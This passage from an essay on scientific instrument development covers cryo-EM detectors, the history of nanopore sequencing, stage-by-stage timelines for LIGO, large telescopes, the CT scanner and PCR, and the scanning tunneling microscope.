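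Film still worked well for some molecules. In 2013 Hong Zhou's group used it to reach 3.5 Å for the hepatitis B core, a shell made of many copies of one protein. Each image of the shell contains dozens of views of that protein, which partly made up for the blur. Film held back the study of molecules without that symmetry, including most of those biologists wanted to see.

### The next weak parts

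With the improved detectors, Henderson could see that the first frames of each recording were among the worst, although they should have been the sharpest because the molecules had suffered the least damage. He concluded in 2017 that movement was the main remaining fault. Motion correction removes movement between frames, but not the blur caused by movement within a frame.

In 2020 two teams reached atomic resolution, at which individual atoms appear separately. Their resolutions were 1.22 and 1.25 Å, very close to the 1.2 Å threshold given in *Atomic resolution cryo-EM at 200 keV* (Danev, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 2026). Both succeeded mainly by improving parts of the microscope other than the camera. One team used an electron source with a more uniform energy output and a new energy filter. The other filtered the beam to make its energies more uniform and added a device that corrected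 a fault in the lens. Uniform energy matters at this level of detail because electrons of slightly different energies focus at different distances, much as colours did in Galileo's lenses.

Both teams imaged apoferritin, an unusually rigid and symmetrical protein, so their results show what the microscopes can do. Most proteins still give poorer maps. Danev and colleagues have since reached 1.24 Å with a cheaper microscope and measured a B-factor of 39 Å². At that B-factor, going from 3 Å to 2 Å takes about fifteen times as many images, compared with about a thousand times as many at 100 Å².

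### How many structures each method produces

The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of molecular structures, released 67 electron microscopy structures in 2012, 119 in 2013 and 7,240 in 2025 (RCSB PDB, *PDB Statistics* for electron microscopy). X-ray crystallography still produced more in 2025, with 10,083 structures, but its output has hardly grown since 2016 (RCSB PDB, *PDB Statistics* for X-ray crystallography).

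| Method | All structures in the archive, June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray crystallography | 204,327 | 80% |
| Electron microscopy | 34,316 | 14% |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance | 14,761 | 6% |
| All methods | 254,186 | |

The totals come from RCSB PDB's *PDB Data Distribution by Experimental Method and Molecular Type*. They are at best a rough guide to discoveries, because one set of cryo-EM images often yields several entries for different states of the same molecule. The kinds of molecule matter more than the totals. Subramaniam and colleagues report more than ten times as many structures of native membrane protein complexes from cryo-EM as from crystallography. Egelman (2026), in *The resolution revolution revisited*, counts about 1,800 ribosome maps better than 4 Å. No ribosome map from cryo-EM had reached that resolution at the start of 2013.

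### Spotting the weakest part in advance

A component is promising to improve when the instrument falls far short of what physics allows and measurements trace the gap to that component. In cryo-EM, the gap was visible from 1995, when Henderson published his estimate of the physical limit, but tracing it took longer. The B-factor showed that the problem lay in the images, and engineers could measure a detector's DQE without any protein in the microscope. These measurements made the detector a promising part to improve years before a better one was on sale.

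Guessing without such measurements works badly. Henderson was right to suspect the recording medium when he had them, but he had also suspected it in the 1970s, without them, and was wrong. In 1975 he and Nigel Unwin used flat crystals and an electron microscope to map the membrane protein bacteriorhodopsin at 7 Å. Nothing in their method seemed to limit them to 7 Å, so they suspected the film and the machines that scanned it. They tested different films and built better scanners, but gained very little. By 1986 they had images with visible detail beyond 4 Å, but the phases from different images disagreed completely at anything finer than about 6 Å. The cause was a slight tilt of the electron beam, and the images agreed once they added two numbers to their program to correct for it.

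A gap can also have several causes. If the new detectors had been efficient but slow, the blur from movement would have remained, and the resolution of Bai and colleagues' ribosome structure would have stayed at about 6.5 Å. It was also unclear beforehand how much motion correction would help. When direct detectors had been used earlier to record viruses, they had improved the resolution less than expected.

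In crystallography, nobody needed to calculate a theoretical limit to see the gap, because the photographs of pepsin already contained finer detail than anyone could turn into a picture. When the data are better than the result, the weak part must come after the detector. It may be a missing measurement, as for Perutz, or a missing calculation, as for the tilted beam.

If an instrument already performs at its physical limit, improving a component will achieve little. Egerton and Nave (2026), in *Damage-limited resolution for X-ray and electron microscopy of organic specimens*, find that radiation damage now limits resolution for a growing range of samples. Further progress on these samples depends on moving that limit. Cooling them almost to the temperature of liquid helium, for instance, slows beam-induced disorder by a factor of about 1.5.

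The limit may also be less firm than it looks. Kühlbrandt, citing Henderson's 1995 paper, gives 38,000 daltons as the smallest molecule that cryo-EM could handle with perfect images. In 2025 a group published a structure of half a haemoglobin molecule, which weighs 32,000 daltons. Anyone who finds an instrument close to its calculated limit should therefore check the calculation's assumptions before concluding that the instrument can't be improved.

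## Counting obstacles that must be solved in order: DNA sequencing and the nanopore

Cryo-EM improved quickly once direct detectors arrived because most of the method around the camera already worked. An instrument that doesn't exist yet usually faces several obstacles. If they are independent, separate groups can work on them at the same time, and the whole job takes about as long as the slowest one. If each obstacle must be solved before work on the next can start, the times add up.

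Nanopore sequencing, which reads DNA by pulling it through a tiny hole, took 25 years to get from a notebook sketch to a device that outsiders could use. Its inventors wrote down most of the obstacles by 1996, so we can check which ones had to wait until others were solved.

### Sequencing before the nanopore

Sequencing DNA means reading the order of its bases. Fred Sanger's group in Cambridge read the first complete DNA genome, a small virus's, with a method from 1975, according to UKRI's *Transforming diagnostics and virus tracking with nanopore sequencing*. In 1977 Sanger published a better method, which dominated for the next thirty years. In it, a polymerase copies the DNA, but the mixture contains a few altered bases that end the copy wherever they are added. If the altered bases are all A's, every copy that stops early ends at an A. Sorting the copies by length shows where the A's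 are, and the same procedure locates the other three bases.

By the late 1980s, machines were reading DNA using coloured labels. They could read only 500 to 600 bases at a time, so laboratories broke a genome into fragments and used a program to fit the overlapping "reads" together. *Cost Categories*, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), assumes that each base has to be read six times on average. A human genome has 3 billion bases, so this takes about 33 million reads.

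The machines that followed in the mid-2000s fixed millions of fragments to a surface, added bases step by step and photographed the whole surface after each step. The commonest ones read only 75 to 150 bases at a stretch, so a genome needed about 900 million reads, but each read cost very little. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give the cost at the institute's sequencing centres:

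| Date | Cost per human genome | Type of machine |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | Sanger |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | Sanger |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | Massively parallel |
| October 2011 | $7,700 | Massively parallel |
| May 2022 | $562 | Massively parallel |

The cost halved about every 20 months up to October 2007 and about every 5 months over the next four years. Part of the later fall comes from a switch to an easier task. From 2008 the figures assume that a laboratory compares its reads with the existing human sequence instead of assembling a genome from scratch.

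Sanger machines produced the reference human genome, finished in 2003, which showed that people have far fewer genes than most biologists had expected. The parallel machines made it affordable to compare the DNA of thousands of people. They also suited ancient DNA, which has already broken into short pieces, and in 2010 they produced a draft of the Neanderthal genome.

Short reads fail on repetitive DNA. If the same 10,000 bases occur in several places, a read of 100 bases from inside the repeat could have come from any of them. Only a read that extends past the end of the repeat shows which place it came from.

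### A current through a hole

David Deamer, a biologist at the University of California, Davis, studied how molecules cross membranes. In 1989 he had the idea for nanopore sequencing while driving and pulled over to sketch it in a notebook. *Three decades of nanopore sequencing* (Deamer, Akeson and Branton, 2016) reproduces the pages, dated 25 June.

A thin membrane separates two chambers of salt water, and a protein with a hole through it (the nanopore) provides the only passage. A voltage drives a small, steady current of ions through the hole. DNA is negatively charged, so the voltage also pulls a strand through. The strand blocks some of the ions, and because the four bases differ in shape, each should reduce the current by a different amount. The Coulter counter had used the same principle since the 1950s to count blood cells.

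Deamer had no pore wide enough for DNA, although biologists had published evidence in 1986 that α-hemolysin, a toxin from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, makes a suitable hole. He didn't mention his idea to his friend Daniel Branton, a Harvard biologist, for two years, and only around then learned that John Kasianowicz was studying α-hemolysin at a government laboratory in Maryland. They tried it together in late 1993 according to Deamer and colleagues, or a year earlier according to What is Biotechnology?'s *Nanopore sequencing*. Little happened until the voltage passed 100 millivolts, when the current began to drop for a few milliseconds at a time.

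In *Characterization of individual polynucleotide molecules using a membrane channel*, Kasianowicz, Brandin and colleagues (1996) showed in two ways that the drops came from strands passing through the pore, not from tangled strands bumping into it. Longer strands blocked the current for proportionally longer. They also used PCR to count the DNA molecules that reached the far chamber. With 35 pores, they estimated 1,300 blockades a minute and found 1,250 molecules a minute. With six pores the match was poorer, at 150 blockades and 80 molecules a minute, but the counting method could only reliably tell apart amounts that differed by at least a factor of two.

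### What the inventors foresaw

The 1996 paper ends with five conditions for sequencing:

1. Each base must change the current in its own way.
2. The narrowest part of the pore must sense only one base at a time.
3. The electronics must be fast enough to keep up with the strand.
4. The strand must hardly ever slip backwards.
5. The pore and membrane must survive the heat or chemicals that keep DNA from folding up.

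Deamer and Branton went further in the patent they filed in March 1995 with Kasianowicz and two others, including George Church, a Harvard geneticist who had independently thought of a similar scheme. In the patent, *Characterization of Individual Polymer Molecules Based on Monomer-Interface Interactions*, Church, Deamer and colleagues (1998) suggest using a polymerase to move the DNA, list several other pores to try, and propose chemically modified bases in case the natural ones prove too hard to tell apart.

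They were wrong to think existing recording equipment was fast enough, as the 1996 measurements already suggested. Two typical blockades, from strands averaging 210 bases, lasted 300 and 1,300 microseconds, or about 1.4 and 6 microseconds per base.

A rough calculation shows why that is too fast. The open pore carried 120 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere), or about 750 ions per microsecond. A strand blocks at least 85% of them, leaving at most about 110. Suppose two bases differ by one picoampere, or about 6 ions per microsecond. The number of ions passing in a microsecond varies at random by about 10, which hides the difference. Over 100 microseconds, the difference grows to about 620 ions and the random variation only to about 105, though amplifiers add more noise. Deamer and colleagues also put the minimum at about 100 microseconds per base.

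### Slowing the strand

Researchers could study the bases without solving the speed problem by stopping the strand. In 2005 the groups of Hagan Bayley and Reza Ghadiri put a bulky loop on the end of a strand so that it jammed in the pore. They could then detect a single A among C's. By 2009 Bayley's group had distinguished all four bases in jammed strands.

Sequencing required DNA to move through the pore one base at a time, which is how a polymerase moves along a strand. In 2007 researchers reported that an enzyme attached to the DNA slowed it greatly but did not move it in regular steps. The early polymerases that could take steps let go of the DNA under the voltage that pulled on it, and the best result by 2010 was two steps in a row.

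That year a group at Santa Cruz, where Deamer now worked, tried the polymerase of phi29, a virus that infects bacteria. This enzyme stayed on the pore more than 10,000 times as long as a standard polymerase. But it created a new problem, because it could start copying the DNA before the strand reached the pore. The group solved this by attaching short pieces of DNA that kept the enzyme idle until the pore had captured the strand. By 2012 the group could step through 25 bases, forwards and backwards, and repeat this with up to 500 strands in one pore.

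Others tried to control the strand without an enzyme. *Stepping stones in DNA sequencing*, a review from 2012, describes IBM's plan to do this with a pore made of alternating layers of metal and insulator. Simulations looked promising, but IBM had not yet shown that the design worked.

### Finding a shorter pore

Researchers established in 2001 that the narrow part of α-hemolysin is 5 nanometres (billionths of a metre) long and holds about 12 bases, all of which affect the current. Bayley's group tried to fix this problem by modifying the protein.

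Jens Gundlach, a physicist at the University of Washington, used a different pore. MspA, from the bacterium *Mycobacterium smegmatis*, is shaped like a funnel, and its narrowest part is at most 0.6 nanometres long. Nobody knew this until crystallographers published its structure in 2004. Natural MspA does not let DNA through, because negative charges lining the hole repel it. Gundlach's group replaced those charges and reported the first working mutants in 2008. In 2010 the group distinguished all four bases.

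In October 2011 Max Cherf took the phi29 enzyme from Santa Cruz to Gundlach's laboratory in Seattle. He and Elizabeth Manrao combined it with the MspA pore and soon saw the current repeat a pattern of three levels, as expected for a test strand that repeated the bases C, A and T. The two groups presented the result four months later, having combined the enzyme and pore in far less time than it took to develop them.

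### Decoding overlapping signals

MspA still didn't meet the second condition of 1996. Up to five neighbouring bases affect the current through the pore at once. Five bases can occur in 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, and many of these give nearly the same current.

Software got round this by using the overlap between successive readings. When the strand moves by one base, four of the five bases in the pore stay the same, so only four of the 1,024 combinations can come next. ACGTA, for example, must be followed by CGTA plus one new base. The program looks for the sequence of bases that best fits the whole series of currents. The mathematics dates from the 1960s, but nobody could apply it to real signals until a strand had moved steadily through a good pore.

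The same experiments exposed errors that nobody could have measured earlier. An enzyme steps at irregular intervals, and if a step is too quick, the program misses a base. In a long run of A's the current doesn't change, so the program has to estimate the number of A's from the time they take, which is unreliable because the steps are irregular.

### From one pore to 512

The 1996 experiment used one pore in a film of fat stretched across a hole a tenth of a millimetre wide. At 30 bases a second, a typical speed for the first commercial devices, a single pore would take about three years to read 3 billion bases once.

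Bayley and three colleagues founded Oxford Nanopore Technologies in 2005. In 2008 the company licensed the patents for reading whole strands. It began a concentrated effort in 2010, announced the MinION in February 2012 and supplied the first ones to outside laboratories in June 2014. The MinION weighs about 100 grams and plugs into a laptop. It has 2,048 pores, each in its own membrane, and reads from the best 512 at once. The company used a polymer membrane, which *DNA/RNA hybrids avoid channel gating* describes as stronger than the natural kind.

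Researchers could develop chips without waiting for the enzyme or MspA. In 2010, before anyone had read a sequence with a nanopore, NHGRI was funding groups that planned chips with thousands to millions of pores. But manufacturing was expensive. The trade magazine GEN reported that Oxford Nanopore had raised more than $800 million before it went public.

### Accuracy, long reads and a new rival

At Santa Cruz the first MinIONs read 66% of bases correctly in June 2014, and new enzymes and software raised this to 85% by November. Five laboratories later reached 92 to 93% by reading both strands of each molecule. By combining many reads, one group assembled the *E. coli* genome from nanopore data alone with 99.4% accuracy, which still leaves roughly 28,000 errors in 4.6 million bases.

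Malina, in *Driving Toward Nanopores*, puts the accuracy of single reads above 95% by 2024. Oxford Nanopore reports above 99% for its newest pores and slowest software. Malina attributes much of the improvement to neural networks, which use a longer stretch of the signal than earlier programs did, and cites a comparison in which they raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. He admits that their effect is hard to separate from that of better pores, because the company retrains its software for every new pore.

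Long reads were useful even when they were inaccurate. *Why Are Long-Read Sequencing Methods Revolutionizing Microbiome Analysis?* reports single reads of more than 4 million bases. In 2022 an international consortium published the first complete human genome, adding the 8% that earlier methods had left out, most of it repetitive. The consortium relied mainly on reads of about 20,000 bases from a rival company, Pacific Biosciences, which were more accurate than nanopore reads. It used nanopore reads of 100,000 bases or more to span the longest repeats, so Malina is too generous in crediting nanopores with the complete genome.

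In February 2025 the Swiss company Roche announced a rival method called sequencing by expansion. An enzyme copies the DNA using modified building blocks, and the copy then unfolds into a molecule about fifty times as long as the original. Bulky markers on this molecule represent the four bases. They are spaced widely enough to pass through the pore one at a time, and each stays there until a pulse of voltage moves it on. This avoids both the speed problem and the overlap. The 1995 patent had similarly suggested that modified bases might help. However, the machine reads a copy instead of the original molecule, and its reads are hundreds of bases long instead of hundreds of thousands.

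### Which obstacles had to wait

| Obstacle | Foreseen by | Overcome | What the work had to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a strand through a pore | 1989 | 1993–1996 | A suitable pore |
| Telling four bases apart | 1995 | 2005–2009, in jammed strands | A strand in a pore |
| Moving the strand in slow steps | 1995 | 2010–2012 | A strand in a pore |
| Sensing fewer bases at once | 1995 | 2008–2010, in part | A strand in a pore; for MspA, its structure (2004) |
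| Making many pores and strong membranes | 1996, in part | 2010–2014 | Very little |
| Enzyme starting too early | Not foreseen | 2012 | An enzyme that held on |
| Decoding overlapping signals | Not foreseen | From 2012 | The enzyme and pore together |
| Irregular steps and runs of one base | Not foreseen | Improved since 2014, not eliminated | The enzyme and pore together |

After 1996, separate groups could have worked on the next four obstacles at the same time, and to some extent they did. The obstacles had to be solved in order at the beginning, when everything depended on getting a strand through a pore, and near the end, when faults appeared only in a nearly complete device. A list of obstacles drawn up at the start is therefore likely to miss some. It can also include some that don't need solving, since software made it unnecessary to sense one base at a time.

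### What more money or more people would have saved

Hardly anyone was working on nanopore sequencing in 1996. Harvard's patent office had thought it a "wild idea that was never going to work" until Church argued for it, and both *Nature* and *Science* rejected the 1996 paper. Deamer and Branton had begun with $50,000 from the National Science Foundation for two years' work. Schloss's *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* also reports a 1995 grant from NHGRI.

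Much more money became available from 2004, when NHGRI began a programme to cut the cost of a genome 10,000-fold in ten years. The cost had fallen 7,200-fold by January 2014, but because of the parallel machines. Deamer and colleagues, who received some of the money, write that the programme sped up progress substantially. But the structure of MspA and the founding of Oxford Nanopore came at about the same time, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the money was responsible.

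The history of the enzyme is better evidence. The inventors proposed using a polymerase in 1995, but the earliest tests of enzymes on pores that Deamer and colleagues cite are from 2007. The work then took about five years. Biochemists in Madrid had already reported in 1989 that phi29 polymerase copies very long stretches of DNA without letting go. A well-funded group that started in 1996 could plausibly have had a working ratchet by about 2001.

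The search for a pore would have been harder to speed up. A large team that tested every known pore in 1997 would probably have rejected MspA, because the natural version doesn't let DNA through. Before 2004 nobody had a good reason to modify it. With more people, it might have taken three years instead of six to get from the pore's structure to telling the four bases apart. If the enzyme and the chips had been ready by then, outside laboratories might have had a device around 2010, four years earlier than they did.

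The time saved could have been greater if a modified α-hemolysin had worked well enough for sequencing, because the protein's structure was published in 1996. Bayley's modified versions could distinguish the four bases in strands held still, but it is unclear whether they would have produced readable signals from moving strands. If they had, a crude sequencer might have existed by the early 2000s. It would probably have stayed crude for longer than the MinION did, because the neural networks that later improved the MinION's accuracy became practical only in the 2010s.

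## Splitting development time into design, fabrication, calibration and adoption

The 25 years that nanopore sequencing took are a poor guide to how long another instrument will take. It is more useful to know how long each kind of work took, because extra money, people or computing speed up some kinds much more than others. Four stages cover most of the work:

- **Design** runs from the first idea to a specification that someone could build.
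- **Fabrication** covers making, buying and assembling the parts.
- **Calibration** runs from assembled hardware to measurements that people can trust. For a large facility it includes commissioning, which means getting all the parts to work together.
- **Adoption** runs from the first trusted measurement to routine use by people who did not build the instrument.

Prototypes are hard to classify because each one goes through its own design, fabrication and calibration. The simplest rule is to count a prototype as design if people built it mainly to learn how to build the final instrument.

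Time spent waiting for money is not part of any of the four stages. The Canary Islands astronomy institute IAC (2026) reports that the partners in the Thirty Meter Telescope could not agree in September to accept Spain's offer of funds to start building it there. The telescope has had a detailed design for more than a decade, so counting the years since then as design time would greatly exaggerate how long such a telescope takes to design.

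### How the stages add up

The basic formula is

total time = design + fabrication + calibration + adoption + waiting.

Stages often overlap, so each period should count only once, under whatever was holding up the next step. Some stages also repeat. If a team has to build, test and correct something several times, then

time for the stage = number of rounds × length of a round.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, worked out in 1967 how much a computer gains if only part of its work gets faster. The same reasoning applies here. Suppose a share p of the total time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same. The new total is the old one multiplied by (1 − p + p/s), so

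speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If design takes 40% of a project's time, making design ten times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.56. Making design instantaneous gives 1.67. In general, speeding up a stage that takes a fraction p of the time can speed up the project by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p).

The limit assumes that speeding up one part leaves the rest unchanged, which may not be true of a stage made up of repeated rounds. Suppose a stage takes 50 rounds of 14 days, with two days of each round spent on analysis. Instant analysis would cut the stage from 700 days to 600. Choosing experiments better, so that 25 rounds are enough, would cut it to 350, because each round avoided also saves 12 days of laboratory work. An AI could therefore save more time by choosing experiments well than by analysing them quickly.

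### LIGO's two sets of detectors

LIGO has observatories in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Each splits a laser beam and sends the halves down two perpendicular 4-kilometre arms with mirrors at the ends. A gravitational wave stretches one arm and squeezes the other, which changes how the returning beams combine.

According to Northwestern University (2016), the physicist Rainer Weiss published the first serious analysis of such a detector in 1972. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) began paying Caltech and MIT for development in 1979, and the two universities proposed building LIGO in December 1989. NSF's board approved the plan within six months, but construction didn't begin until July 1994. In between, Congress approved the first funding in 1991, NSF chose the two sites in 1992, and engineers started designing the vacuum system in 1993 (LIGO, 2010).

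Fabrication took almost six years. The first raw glass for the mirrors arrived in December 1996, the first polished glass in June 1997 and the first finished mirrors in May 1998. The first fully measured mirror didn't reach Hanford until December 1998. This didn't hold up the project much, because the vacuum system there had passed its acceptance tests only a month earlier.

In October 2000 the LIGO team first "locked" one of its detectors, using control systems to hold the mirrors steady enough for laser light to build up between them. Reaching the planned sensitivity took about five more years. LIGO's 2010 chronology dates this to November 2005, a later LIGO chronology to March 2005, and LIGO's website to 2006. Teams approach their target gradually, so the exact end of calibration is often unclear.

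By October 2007, the detectors had collected a full year of data without detecting anything. A second run, with improved detectors, ended in October 2010 with the same result. The plan approved in 1990 already included a second, more advanced set of detectors, although Northwestern's account implies that scientists redesigned LIGO because of these failures. Thorne and Weiss, two of LIGO's founders, explain that the first set used proven technology and might have detected waves, while the second would very probably do so. They thought the leap from prototypes to advanced detectors was too big for one step.

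The team designed the advanced detectors to reach ten times farther than the earlier ones, and so cover a thousand times the volume of space. At that sensitivity, nine hours of observing would cover as much as the year of data that ended in 2007. The team installed the detectors between October 2010 and October 2014, and the detectors recorded a signal from two colliding black holes on 14 September 2015.

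| Period | Main activity | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 to December 1989 | Design, including prototypes | 18 |
| December 1989 to July 1994 | Waiting for approval, money and sites, with some design | 4.6 |
| July 1994 to May 2000 | Fabricating the first detectors | 5.8 |
| May 2000 to November 2005 | Calibrating them | 5.5 |
| November 2005 to October 2010 | Observing and upgrading, with no detection | 4.9 |
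| October 2010 to October 2014 | Installing the advanced detectors | 4.0 |
| October 2014 to September 2015 | Calibrating them | 0.9 |

The total is 43.7 years. If design had taken no time, the detection would still have taken 25.7 years, so LIGO's development would have been 1.7 times as fast. Making design and both calibrations ten times as fast would have cut the total to about 22 years. These figures overstate the time saved, because the 18 years counted as design included building and testing prototypes.

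The second calibration was far quicker than the first, which supports Thorne and Weiss's case for two steps. The team had already learned to run a detector of that size and had tried some of the advanced parts on the old ones. But the comparison overstates the speedup, because Advanced LIGO was still well short of its planned sensitivity when it made its first detection. By May 2015 both new detectors could sense colliding neutron stars more than 50 megaparsecs (about 160 million light years) away, compared with about 15 megaparsecs for the old ones. They could therefore search roughly 37 times the volume of space, so ten days of observing covered as much as a year had before.

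Waiting for money probably delayed LIGO midway through its development, too. NSF's board approved the advanced detectors in October 2004, but the project didn't start until April 2008, and installation began two and a half years after that. If the project had started immediately, installation might have begun three years earlier, when the first long run ended in October 2007. Three years is an upper limit, because engineers were still demonstrating the more powerful laser in 2005, and installing earlier would have meant losing the chance to test advanced parts on the old detectors.

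### Six instruments compared

The large telescopes took about as long as LIGO. The James Webb Space Telescope, which observes infrared light from space, goes back to a workshop in September 1989, according to STScI's *Key JWST Events*. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs the whole southern sky every few nights, traces its origins to conversations in the early 1990s. The European Southern Observatory (ESO) is building the Extremely Large Telescope (ELT), also in Chile, with a main mirror 39 metres wide. ESO's *Timeline* for the telescope starts with a detailed study in December 2006.

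The CT scanner, which calculates a picture of a slice through the body from X-rays taken at many angles, fits in a hospital room. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, had the idea for it in 1967.

| Instrument | Idea or first study | Building starts | Assembled | Trusted measurements | Routine use by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO, first detectors | 1972 | July 1994 | May 2000 (first of three) | November 2005 | No detections to use |
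| LIGO, advanced detectors | 1984 | April 2008 | October 2014 | September 2015 | Public alerts from 2019 |
| Webb | September 1989 | 2004 | 2019 | July 2022 | July 2022 |
| Rubin | Early 1990s | 2015 | March 2025 | June 2026 | 2026 |
| ELT | December 2006 | 2014 | 2028 to 2029 (planned) | December 2030 (planned) | After 2030 |
| CT scanner | 1967 | Late 1960s | 1971 | October 1971, first patient | From 1973 |
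| PCR | Spring 1983 | September 1983 | December 1983, first copies | November 1984 | From November 1987 |

Some of these dates depend on how one defines each phase. Webb's calibration took about six months if it began with the launch in December 2021, but about five years if it began in 2017, when, according to NASA, engineers tested the telescope and its instruments together in a giant vacuum chamber.

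The CT scanner and PCR reached trusted measurements in under five years, largely because each round of testing and changes was short. Hounsfield's first laboratory rig took nine days to collect the data for one picture, but he could then change something and try again. By contrast, replacing LIGO's detectors took four years, and nobody could repair Webb after launch.

Adoption is much quicker for a telescope like Webb or Rubin than it was for PCR. PCR took about a year and a half to give reliable results, and another three years passed before laboratories could buy a machine for it. With a telescope, the observatory's staff run the hardware, so outside astronomers need only the data.

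### Slow parts and the order of work

The ELT's main mirror has 798 segments. The first 18 blanks reached the company that polishes them in August 2019, and the first 18 finished segments arrived in Chile in January 2024, almost four and a half years later. *Status of the Extremely Large Telescope* (Spyromilio, 2026) reports that almost half the segments were in Chile by late March 2026, so deliveries after the first batch averaged about 15 segments a month. A second polishing line would have sped up the later deliveries but probably not the first, since much of those four and a half years must have gone on learning to make the segments and setting up production.

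A part can take many years to develop without delaying an instrument's first observations. *Groot Nederlands onderdeel voor Extremely Large Telescope klaar* (Nouwen, 2026) describes a mechanism for MICADO, one of the first cameras for the Extremely Large Telescope (ELT), that holds dozens of filters on three wheels, each 1.5 metres across. Its Dutch builders delivered it after 18 years of development. The ELT won't be ready for any camera until 2029, so delivering the mechanism sooner would not by itself have brought the first observations forward.

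Starting slow parts early saves time if someone will pay for them. The software billionaires Charles Simonyi and Bill Gates gave $30 million for Rubin's mirrors in 2007, eight years before construction officially began. Rubin's engineers also didn't wait for the main camera, the largest digital camera in the world, to test the rest of the observatory. They used a smaller camera for the tests in 2024 and installed the main one in March 2025.

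Schedules for fabrication still tend to slip. In 2023, when the ELT was half built, the second half was expected to go nearly twice as fast because the first had included final design work, prototypes and the pandemic, according to Astronomy Now's *ESO reports good progress building the Extremely Large Telescope*. First light, the telescope's first test observations, was then due in 2028. ESO (2025) moved it to March 2029, citing harsh weather, slow technical development and equipment that failed during manufacturing. ESO's *An update on the world’s biggest eye on the sky* (2026) puts the project at more than 75% complete in July 2026. The first half took about eight and a half years from approval, and the next quarter took about three. At that rate, the second half will go about 1.4 times as fast as the first, though percent complete is only a rough measure of progress.

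### Hunting for noise

Calibration is slow partly because large errors hide small ones. Independent sources of noise combine as

total noise = √(a² + b² + c² + …).

If three sources have sizes 10, 5 and 3, the total is 11.6. Removing the smallest lowers the total only to 11.2, a change a team could easily miss, while halving the largest lowers it to 7.7. So the team usually has to deal with the largest source first, and may discover the next one only afterwards. More people can help trace each source, but much of the work still has to be done in sequence.

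At Livingston, ground vibrations, partly from nearby logging, made it hard to keep the detector locked. After three scientific runs, the team spent March to June 2004 installing a system to cancel the vibrations. An earthquake in Washington State had already disrupted work at Hanford in 2001.

Rubin started its ten-year survey on 29 June 2026, 15 months after installing its main camera. According to NSF, the decision to start depended on image quality, survey speed, reliability and the accuracy of the calibration. Well before the survey began, the observatory had already found more than 11,000 new asteroids in about six weeks of early observations. Rubin Observatory's *2026-07-10 Early Operations Update -> Start of LSST* (2026) mentions plans to keep improving the images over the following year.

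### Hubble's misshapen mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990, and within about two months its engineers knew it could not focus properly. Perkin-Elmer had polished the 2.4-metre main mirror very precisely to the wrong shape, about 2 micrometres too flat at the edge. Technicians had checked the shape with an optical device in which one lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Two simpler tests had revealed the fault, but the company dismissed them because it believed the faulty device was more accurate. Nobody tested the whole telescope on the ground, which would have been expensive.

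Perkin-Elmer finished polishing in 1981. If someone had believed the simpler tests then, the company could have kept polishing, which would probably have taken months. Instead, astronomers worked with blurred images until astronauts fitted corrective optics in December 1993. Skipping a test seemed to shorten fabrication, but it added more than three years of calibration and a space shuttle mission. A mistake takes more work to correct the later anyone finds it, because correcting it means repeating or working around everything done since.

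Webb's engineers could not count on a repair mission, so they had to find such mistakes on the ground. After a first trial of folding and unfolding the sunshield in 2017, they learned that they would need several more months. GAO, the US government's auditor, warned at the time that problems are most likely to emerge, and schedules to slip, during assembly and testing. Delays at that stage can be a good sign if the same problems would otherwise be found in orbit.

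### Users as inventors

Instruments that other laboratories have to own and operate spread more slowly. *The dominant role of users in the scientific instrument innovation process* (1976), by the economist Eric von Hippel, traces the origins of 111 innovations in such instruments that manufacturers went on to sell. The innovations were in gas chromatographs (which separate mixtures), nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometers, ultraviolet spectrophotometers and transmission electron microscopes.

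Von Hippel could establish who built the first working version of 94 of the innovations. Users, typically scientists who wanted the instrument for research, built 72 of them (77%), and manufacturers built the other 22. Users built the original version of all four instruments, 36 of the 44 major improvements and 32 of the 46 minor ones. Manufacturers contributed mainly by turning the users' versions into reliable products and selling them.

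If inventors are usually users, at least one laboratory uses a new instrument routinely as soon as it works. Everyone else has to copy it or wait for a company to redesign it for people with less skill and patience. Adoption can therefore include a second, smaller round of design, fabrication and calibration, as it did when Cetus and Perkin-Elmer turned a crude temperature cycler into a product. Buyers then have to learn to use the instrument, which took practice even with Galileo's simple telescope.

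The study leaves out devices that no company ever sold, so it can't show how often adoption fails. It also covers only four kinds of instrument, all commercial successes, so the 77% may not hold for others, such as modern DNA sequencers, which need expensive chip manufacturing that few users could do themselves.

### Late compared with what?

The table of six instruments has a similar bias, because all of them got built or are well on the way. Official figures on delays cover more projects, but they measure how late projects ran against their plans and give little information about how long each stage took. For example, Fox News reported in about 2019 that NASA's major projects were launching an average of 13 months late, according to GAO.

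The length of a delay also depends on which planned date it is measured from. GAO counted Webb's December 2021 launch as 90 months late, which implies an original date of June 2014. But Fox News gives the original target as 2007, which would make Webb about 14 years late. Anyone estimating a new instrument's schedule would do better to start with the dates when similar projects actually finished each stage, and to include abandoned projects.

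## Recognising an instrument that can be built fast: the scanning tunneling microscope

The scanning tunneling microscope (STM) maps surfaces finely enough to show single atoms. Four people at IBM's research laboratory near Zurich had its basic principle working in 27 months and published their most famous image with it about two years later. An earlier instrument, the Topografiner, which Russell Young built at the US National Bureau of Standards, worked in nearly the same way but never got that far. Comparing the two helps to show why the STM could be developed so quickly.

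### A current that measures distance

An STM holds a sharp metal tip a few angstroms above a surface that conducts electricity. Quantum mechanics lets a few electrons cross the gap, which is called tunneling, and a small voltage turns them into a steady current I:

I ∝ exp(−1.025 √φ s),

where s is the gap in angstroms and φ is the height of the energy barrier in electronvolts. The barrier is roughly the work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of the metal. With a typical φ of 4.5, widening the gap by one angstrom cuts the current by a factor of exp(1.025 × 2.12), or about 9.

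The tip sits on a piezoelectric ceramic, which changes length slightly with the voltage across it. As the tip sweeps across the surface line by line, a feedback circuit raises or lowers it to keep the current steady, and the voltage the circuit applies to the ceramic records the height. Keeping the current within 10% keeps the gap between tip and surface within about 0.04 Å. The current also depends on how the surface's electrons are arranged, so the image is not purely a map of height.

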